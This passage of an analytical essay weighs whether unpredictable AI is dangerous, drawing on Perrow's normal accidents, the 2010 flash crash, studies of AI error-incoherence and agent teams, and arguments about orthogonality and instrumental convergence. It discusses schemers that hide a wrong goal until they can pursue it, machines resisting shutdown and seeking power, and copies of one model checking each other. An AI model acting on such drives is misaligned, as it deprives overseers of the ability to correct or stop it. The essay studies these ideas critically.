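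Omohundro's robot could do each new kind of harm only if someone fitted it with new hardware, whereas a single browser or command line has a vast number of uses. A company that gives an agent a browser to book train tickets may also have enabled it to send emails, buy things and delete files, unless someone has blocked these actions. People still decide what to connect the agent to, as Johnson and Verdicchio insist, but they no longer review every action that the connection allows.

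They also thought that a robot like Omohundro's, which breaks into computers to get more resources, would require a radically different kind of computing. Today's agents run on neural networks, which already existed in 2017, and they can break into computers, although this doesn't show that they want resources.

The remaining limits are physical limits and limits on access. An agent without a robot body can't pick up a knife, and one without a network connection can't reach a bank. Agents are more dangerous than the Twitter chatbot mainly because they can do more, which supports the central objection to premise 3. An agent just as erratic as the chatbot, but with access to a company's payroll, would be a much more serious problem.

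### Why expect harm rather than benefit?

If a system can do a great deal and we have no idea what it will do, it might cause a disaster, but for all we know it might also cure a disease. Ignorance alone gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other. Yampolskiy's proposed measure of surprise has the same symmetry, since a tester can be equally surprised to learn that a system is safe or unsafe.

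Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy come close to accepting this. They answer sceptics who see no evidence that a superintelligence would wish to harm us by saying that there is no evidence for either side, because no superintelligence exists. They then argue that even a very low probability of ending humanity deserves serious attention. But elsewhere they write that a safe superintelligence might remove all the other threats to humanity's existence. Someone who knew nothing about the machine could not rule out that benefit either, and could use the same reasoning to demand that developers hurry.

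A defender of premise 3 therefore needs a reason to reject the symmetry, and there are three serious candidates. Most possible changes to the world might be bad for people, wider variation might make disasters more likely, or unpredictability might matter because someone has to show that the system is safe.

### Whether most possible outcomes are worse

We are never completely ignorant about whether an unpredictable AI system is dangerous, because we know a good deal about people. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that humans depend on their bodies and environment to survive, and would object to many changes they could survive. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, which most ways of rearranging the planet would not provide.

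To see how strong this argument is, suppose that human welfare depends on twenty switches, each either right or wrong, and that eighteen are now right. Flipping one switch at random makes matters worse nine times out of ten. Resetting all twenty at random leaves ten right on average, and leaves at least eighteen right only about once in 5,000 resets. When the present is much better than most of the alternatives, undirected change tends to do harm, and the larger the change, the less likely it is to leave people as well off as before.

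Some writers apply the same reasoning to a machine's goals. The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the usual version, in which a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. The argument concludes that we should expect its goals to be incompatible with our survival unless we have a good reason to think otherwise.

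However, developers don't choose a model's goals at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to a creationist argument that because hardly any of a protein's possible sequences work, nature could never have found one at random. The creationist argument ignores natural selection, which keeps the sequences that work, and training is selective too. Of the possible networks that fit their training data, far more fail on new cases than handle them, yet training usually produces networks that handle them.

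Selection can make an unlikely outcome easy to reach. Setting twenty two-way switches correctly at random has about a one in a million chance. Someone who flips one switch at a time, and keeps each flip that raises a score, needs to try at most twenty flips. But if the score depends on only fifteen of the switches, the other five are left to chance, and all five will be right only once in 32 times.

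The disagreement is about those last five switches. Training may set them correctly too, as when a model learns something general about helping people. Or it may leave them to chance, as happened with Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's robot, whose training never distinguished between reaching a red square and standing on red paint. We can't learn which will happen by counting the possible goals, so we need evidence about training.

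The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system a reason to take over the world, because power and resources help with almost any objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously that if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deploying an agent that it won't seek power. The paper also discusses two critics, Gallow and Thorstad, who criticize the arguments for such a tendency but don't claim to have a comprehensive case against it.

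That cautious conclusion seems right to me as far as it goes, but it depends on much more than unpredictability.

The argument that unpredictable AI is dangerous assumes an agent with goals and enough ability to pursue them. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, explains that the threat in his argument comes from combining unpredictable goals with a rapid, predictable growth in intelligence. Without that growth, a machine with strange goals might achieve nothing, just as an agent that types random characters into a command line will mostly get error messages.

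### Whether wider variation makes disasters likelier

The next reply is that if a system's results vary more, extreme results become more likely, including extremely bad ones. This argument does not require most outcomes to be bad.

Suppose we could measure the harm a system does on a scale where 0 is the usual result, positive numbers are harmful and negative numbers are beneficial. Suppose also that the results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0, and that anything above 3 is a disaster. The standard deviation measures how widely the results vary.

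| Standard deviation | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 22.7% |

Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 makes a disaster about fifty times as likely, even though the average result stays the same. This is the most precise support premise 3 can get, and it is a good argument for some systems, but it needs several further assumptions.

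Unpredictability makes a system dangerous only if the amount of harm it does is hard to predict. A lottery with 60 balls is harder to predict than one with 49, but it is no more dangerous, because the additional results are as harmless as the others.

The system must also be able to cause the disaster. Real systems often have a hard limit on the harm they can do, which a bell curve doesn't capture because it never quite falls to zero. If a Wikipedia bot can do no more than 1 unit of harm, its chance of exceeding a disaster threshold of 3 is zero, however erratic it is. And if a disaster is possible but very unlikely, wider variation may not matter much. With the threshold at 10 instead of 3, doubling the bell curve's standard deviation from 1 to 2 still leaves the chance below one in three million.

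The danger a system poses depends on its average outcome as well as its unpredictability. Suppose outcomes are scored so that lower is better. A predictable system has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a less predictable one has an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The less predictable system has a 0.02 per cent chance of a disaster, against 0.13 per cent for the other. Developers who make a system both more capable and less predictable may therefore make it safer or more dangerous, depending on how far the average moves.

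If the distribution of possible outcomes is symmetrical, widening it makes great benefits more likely by the same amount as disasters. The wider variation is bad overall only if a disaster would be worse than an equally extreme benefit would be good. That is often a reasonable assumption. Few families would stake all their savings on a double-or-nothing coin toss, even though they would lose nothing on average. The assumption is even more reasonable for human extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy any later good luck.

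Unpredictability depends on the observer, so a wide range of forecasts may show only that the observer has more to learn about the system, rather than that its behavior varies widely.

### Showing that a system is safe

The last reply is that nobody can show that an unpredictable system is safe, which matters when the developer has to do so before releasing it. This reply drops the claim that unpredictable systems are more likely to do harm. An engineer who can't work out how much weight a bridge will bear shouldn't open it to lorries, even if it would hold.

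Suppose a team clears a field of a hundred landmines by driving a heavy roller over it. If the mines are new, one pass sets them all off. If they are damp, and each goes off only about half the time, one pass leaves about fifty, a second leaves about twenty-five, and a third still leaves about a dozen. The damp mines are less dangerous to step on, but they are harder to clear, and a person who trusts the roller is in more danger from them than from new ones. Similarly, we learn less from an AI system passing a test when the system might behave differently next time.

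Johnson and Verdicchio's own argument supports this reply. If the people who build and release a system are responsible for what it does, they need a way to find out what it will do. *AI Anxiety* says we should worry about, among others, the people who decide when a system has been tested enough. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that developers can find it hard to judge the safety of some AI products, such as self-driving cars, until the products are in use, when other people are already exposed to the risk.

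Predicting a system's behavior is only one way to show that it is safe. A chess program is safe because it can only move pieces, and a Roomba's owner knows it will stay on the floor without predicting its route. *Extinction Risks from AI* likewise says that people could prevent harm from much more powerful machines either by getting their goals exactly right or by restricting what they can do. Restrictions become harder to rely on as an agent gets more general tools, so they are hardest to rely on for the systems people would find most useful.

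Unpredictability makes it hard to prove either that a system is dangerous or that it is safe. Whether a release goes ahead therefore depends on whether critics must prove danger or developers must prove safety, and unpredictability doesn't settle that. Regulators put the burden of proof on the makers of new medicines, but nobody has to prove that a new board game is harmless. Whether AI developers should bear that burden depends on how bad the harm could be, which is also what people dispute about the precautionary principle.

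Requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe can also block useful ones. If ninety-five of a hundred systems are safe and five are harmful, and no one can tell them apart, a regulator who insists on proof will block all of them. This is worthwhile only if one harmful system does more than nineteen times as much damage as a safe one does good. That is almost certainly not true of software that recommends films, but it could easily be true of a system that could shut down a country's power grid.

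Unpredictability can widen the range of outcomes and weaken the case that a system is safe, but it is not itself a hazard. A defensible version of Premise 3 is that if an AI system can do serious harm and nobody can predict whether it will, its developers cannot show that it is safe without limiting what it can do. This version no longer applies to the lottery or the chess program, but its defender must still show which AI systems can do serious harm.

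## Accidents that complexity causes without any wrong goal

After studying nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will sooner or later have a disastrous accident because of how their parts fit together, even if the operators are competent and nobody intends any harm. Not every complex system is dangerous, since a chess program is harmless, and simple devices such as landmines can be deadly. But if Perrow was right, and some AI systems are of the kind he described, premise 3 can be defended without assuming that machines have bad goals.

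### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory uses two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't quickly understand. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where steps follow a planned and visible order. A system is *tightly coupled* if each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time or slack for anyone to intervene.

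People can usually cope with either of these properties alone. When an assembly line breaks down, everyone can see where. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but if two departments book the same lecture hall, they have time to sort it out. When a system has both, several small failures can combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a normal accident because the possibility is built into the system, not because such accidents are frequent.

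He placed industries and organisations in a two-by-two table, of which these are some examples:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Dams, railways | Assembly lines, post offices |
| **Complex interactions** | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions | Universities, research firms, mines |

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light responded to the command to close, not to the valve's position. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) note in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the operators had trained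 for the anomalies they expected, but not for this combination.

Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately, because there is no time for discussion. A nuclear plant needs both local freedom and central control, which Perrow considered incompatible. He recommended abandoning nuclear power, though not aircraft or chemical plants, whose risks he thought people could reduce at a reasonable cost.

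AI systems belong in different parts of Perrow's table. A chatbot that drafts a letter is internally complex but loosely coupled to the world, because someone reads the letter before sending it. An agent that changes a company's live software every few seconds is much more tightly coupled. The same model could power both, so developers and users partly decide how exposed they are to normal accidents.

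### How safeguards add complexity

Perrow warned that adding safety devices to a dangerous system can cause accidents, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. One of his examples was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Its builders had added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

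A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and one more part adds another 100. The parts in most of these pairs will never affect each other, but engineers have to find out which ones can.

Backups also tend to help less than people calculate when they assume that failures are independent. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 uses. If a second valve fails independently at the same rate, both fail together once in a million uses. But if one in ten of the first valve's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as a power cut, both fail about once in 10,000 uses. The backup is still worth having, but both valves fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Someone who uses one copy of an AI model to check another faces the same problem, because both copies have the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes.

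### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, mostly through automated trading. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2.32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price into account.

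The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon sold what they had bought, largely to one another. In one fourteen-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of that volume sells 4,500 in the next. If the same contracts change hands twice as often, it sells 9,000, even though no new buyer has arrived.

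Share indices, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Other safeguards made matters worse in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Some shares were then sold to placeholder offers to buy, some as low as one cent, that nobody had expected to be used. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier.

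The case fits Perrow's theory well. The programs interacted in a way their owners hadn't planned, and faster than people could follow. The five-second pause worked by loosening the coupling. However, the futures exchange disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that more than half of the company's sales came while prices were rising again. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, also later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing large orders he intended to cancel, and American authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash.

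AI agents that respond to the same information may cause similar trouble. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which agents trading electricity move as a herd and make the market volatile. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a milder problem in an experiment where nine agents divided their requests between two services and could complete eight jobs with a good split. With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

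### Whether careful organisations can prevent such accidents

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to disprove Perrow's theory. On an aircraft carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck close to fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and soon moves on. Yet serious accidents were much rarer than these conditions would suggest. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. They found that crews trained constantly and studied small mistakes. During busy periods, decisions passed from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. This suggests that an organisation can switch between central and local control, which Perrow had thought hardly possible.

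Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, although the record had looked like another success because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The aircraft were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

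A long period without a disaster is consistent with both theories, because Perrow can always answer that the accident hasn't happened yet. Air travel is a better test because it has had enough accidents to show a trend. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft are in Perrow's most dangerous category, and they became more complex over the same period. This is strong evidence against the idea that complexity determines how often accidents happen, but weaker evidence that a new technology will be safe, because airlines and manufacturers learned much of what they know about safety from investigating crashes.

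### Whether anyone saw the disasters coming

Perrow's theory treats a normal accident as something nobody could have foreseen in detail. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call this a common misconception about disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons.

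*Challenger* is their clearest case. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that engineers had repeatedly found damaged after earlier flights. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. Barkett and colleagues explain that experienced people could make this decision in good faith because each flight that survived with damaged seals made the damage look more acceptable. Eventually, those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

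Similar evidence exists about Three Mile Island. In 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover the core at a plant running at full power, but the warning didn't reach the operators in Pennsylvania. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, concluded in 2001 that even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, was not really a normal accident.

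Hindsight probably makes these warnings look clearer than they were. If a large organisation receives a thousand warnings a year and one precedes a disaster, investigators will find that one and ask why nobody listened, but the managers had to pick it out from the other 999. This defence is weak for *Challenger*, where the warning was specific and came only hours before the launch, though it may work for other cases. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose cases that investigators had documented well, so the cases show how organisations drift into danger but not how often this ends in disaster.

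Kroll and colleagues agree with Perrow more than their conclusion suggests. They accept that an accident can happen when every component works as intended, and that designers would probably have removed the danger if they had foreseen it. Both views can be right, because in a large organisation an engineer may be able to predict a failure that the manager who approves the launch can't. Complexity makes this more likely by spreading knowledge across many teams.

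The disagreement affects what people should do. If nobody can foresee an accident, the safest choice is not to build the system, or to loosen its coupling, but if somebody can, it may be enough to ensure that this person has the authority to stop the work. Kroll and colleagues add that a good score on a safety benchmark covers only a component of a system, even when that component is a large AI model. One of their examples is a healthcare program that used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias.

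### Random errors and consistent ones

Whether AI failures will resemble industrial accidents is partly an empirical question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is random and how much is consistent. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has a consistent error, called bias. A scale that shows a different weight each time you step on it has a random one, called variance. For a squared error,

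error = bias² + variance

The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its errors average out exactly.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, of which A is correct, and a model answers it thirty times. It answers A twelve times and B eighteen times, so its average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The ideal average is 1 for A and 0 for the other answers.

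- Bias² is the squared distance from the ideal to the average answer, (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72.
- Variance is the average squared distance from each attempt to the average answer. This is 0.72 for each A and 0.32 for each B, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48.
- The total error is 1.20, so error-incoherence is 0.48/1.20, or 40 per cent.

| Answers in thirty attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
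|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A 12 times, B 18 times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the squared version gave similar results. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks were advanced science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. For most tasks, they collected at least thirty answers to each question.

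Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to each science question at the median amount of reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the group with more reasoning were considerably more incoherent.

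The effect of model size was less clear. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were slightly more incoherent, although this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

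Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent usually can't do this in the real world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be undone and repeated. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail in inconsistent ways, more like an industrial accident than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

### The dispute over the result

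Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the measure requires a known correct answer, which many real tasks don't have. They also believed that the objectives in their tests matched what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing during training, the team expects bias to dominate as models become more capable.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected on LessWrong that the word "incoherence" suggests a muddled agent, whereas the measure describes only what share of a model's error is random. A very capable system that hardly ever fails could score as highly incoherent. The last row of the worked example supports the objection. The model is right nine times out of ten and its three mistakes are identical, yet its error-incoherence is 90 per cent. If a model did the same harmful thing in one attempt out of ten, this measure would count most of the harm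 as random.

RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, but that the effect of longer tasks is "extremely robust". He apologised for a hastily written blog post about the work, and the team revised the post. The paper's summary now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

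They also disagreed about schemers, AI systems that hide a wrong goal until they have a chance to pursue it. RobertM thought the paper assumed they wouldn't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would consistently bring about one unwanted outcome, so its errors would count as bias. That is true only if the tests give it a reason to act, because a schemer that answers every test question correctly makes no errors to measure.

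*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. For some questions, a long argument may be able to justify more answers than a short one can. The spread of answers would then reflect the questions rather than the models. Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but not for the number of answers a long argument can justify.

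Newer models are still inconsistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had agents attempt each programming task five times. Scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but earned them on all five attempts on only 9, while Astra earned them at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found that agents often fail to repeat their successes, and that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. These studies measure how much results vary but not what share of the error is random, so they don't establish whether the Hot Mess result holds for today's models.

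Long tasks give random errors more chances to spoil the result, since a single mistake can be enough. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents from eleven families of models instead drifted gradually away from the methods that usually work. Feedback can interrupt this drift. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), programming agents often recover from mistakes they hadn't noticed, because errors from the software they are working on alert them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen tend to notice their mistakes but remain stuck.

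### Teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, which adds the kind of interactions Perrow worried about. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers. All nine ran on the same Claude model and had the same overall task.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to decide how far to put safety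 before cost.

With all five models, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, many of which were popular but false. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. Nobody could have predicted how a team would do on one of these tasks by testing the model alone or in a team on the other.

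Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between the team and the single agent on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the news task, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the higher figure doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

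Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams level with a single agent or slightly above. On the news task, it closed most of the gap for four of the five models, but only part of it for Opus 4.6. The study tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

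In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models from three developers. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team that can communicate |
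|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value (Claude Opus 5) | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a deadline for software changes | Share of the best possible value (Claude Opus 5) | 92% | 81% |
| Patients needing urgent appointments, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked (GPT-5.6-sol) | 93% | 57% |

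In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. The comparison favours the coordinator because it receives everyone's requests directly, while the agents in a team have to pass information on. The team's disadvantage is realistic, though, since people who use separate agents often have no coordinator they could share.

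The causes of failure differed between settings. In the computing scenarios, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the problem was partly tight coupling. Agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that would complete the order, but that agent often completed it before reading the message. Messaging didn't always help. At the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for teams that could only use shared patient notes and the calendar.

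Paliskara and colleagues found remedies for all four settings, but the remedies differed. A lead agent that ranked jobs by value greatly improved the use of the computing budget, and in the smaller teams it did better than the coordinator. Letting only a lead complete the group bookings made almost no difference, but a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages helped. When the researchers reran failed bookings, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time with this rule and 46 per cent without it. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3.

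These results support Kroll and colleagues' view that better organisation can prevent many accidents in complex systems. But the researchers chose these remedies after watching the teams fail in simulations, where failure hurt nobody. Groups of agents can also form unplanned, as when strangers' agents meet in the same booking system, and then there may be nobody who could appoint a lead or change the rules.

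## The abilities, goals and access that would make an AI system dangerous

The best-known arguments for the danger of advanced AI hold that a system is dangerous if it can do great harm, tends to act harmfully, and has the access it needs. Similarly, a burglar has to be able to open the lock, be willing to steal, and be able to reach the door. An honest locksmith who lives next door is not a threat, because he has the ability and the access but is unwilling to steal. These arguments do not require an AI system to be unpredictable. They also differ from Perrow's argument because they concern systems that do harm competently.

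Just as a hazard does no damage without exposure, these conditions do no damage unless all of them are present. "Tendency" here means how likely a system is to take harmful actions in the situations it meets, whatever the cause. The system might have learned a harmful goal in training, or it could simply be obeying a criminal who tells it to attack a hospital.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

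The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would not necessarily be wise enough to avoid doing so. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He saw nothing paradoxical in a superintelligence whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on an island.

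Chess programs make it plausible that the same ability can serve very different goals. A program searches for moves that lead to positions with a high score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same search becomes just as good at finding ways to lose.

A mind can know a moral truth without acting on it, as people do when they tell lies they know are wrong. This is one answer to some philosophers' objection that there are moral truths, which a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. Another is that Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at choosing means to ends, and a machine could have plenty of that skill without caring about morality.

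The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Developers train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, so in practice high intelligence and decent goals might arrive together. The thesis removes one reason to be confident that a superintelligence would be benign, but we can't infer from it how likely a harmful one is.

### Goals that serve almost any other goal

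In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to do many of the same things. Unless their designers took steps to prevent it, they would resist being switched off, protect their goals from change, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*, because systems with different final goals would pursue the same things as means to those goals.

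Suppose a machine's future can turn out in ten ways. In one of them, somebody switches it off immediately, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If the machine's goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes, being switched off has a one in ten chance of coming first. Nine out of ten possible goals therefore give the machine a reason to stay on, although they differ in what it would do next.

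This argument counts the goals that would give a machine a reason to stay on, but it doesn't measure how strong that reason would be. A machine might slightly prefer to stay on and still do nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. The argument also has the usual weakness of counting arguments, which is that training does not pick goals at random.

Instrumental convergence is a prediction about superintelligence, for example that it will resist being switched off. Writers on AI risk often combine this idea with the claim that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. The two are compatible only if they concern different levels of detail. Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would win at chess without predicting his moves, and we might similarly predict that a machine will gather resources without knowing how. Bostrom took roughly this view, listing convergent goals among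 the ways to predict a superintelligence but warning that it might pursue them in ways that would not occur to us.

On this view, we can predict enough of the machine's behaviour to expect a conflict, and its unpredictability makes it harder to stop. This defence of premise 3 relies on a forecast, which needs evidence.

### Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked for holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival or long-term future. She broke it down into three premises:

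1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed.
2. Their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future from people.

Grace objects to the first because "goal-directed" is vague. The argument works best for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes and so has some reason to control everything that affects them. No physical system can do all the computing this requires, so real systems, from thermostats to people, only approximate it to some degree. She imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would do the job reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy it. She thinks customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules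 to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

A defender can reply that customers also pay for systems that find their own way round obstacles. Grace suggested that, if she was right, most demand might be for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Four years later, developers sell agents that work towards a goal for hours, which is evidence against her guess about demand. It doesn't undermine her main point that goal-directedness comes in degrees and nobody has measured how much of it would be dangerous.

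Grace's objection to the second premise is that an AI's goals don't have to be perfect. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. The question is how close a machine's goals must be to ours, and how close training can bring them. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If you left boredom out of a description of them, for example, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a description of a face also fails if it leaves out the nose, yet image models trained on photographs hardly ever produce faces without noses.

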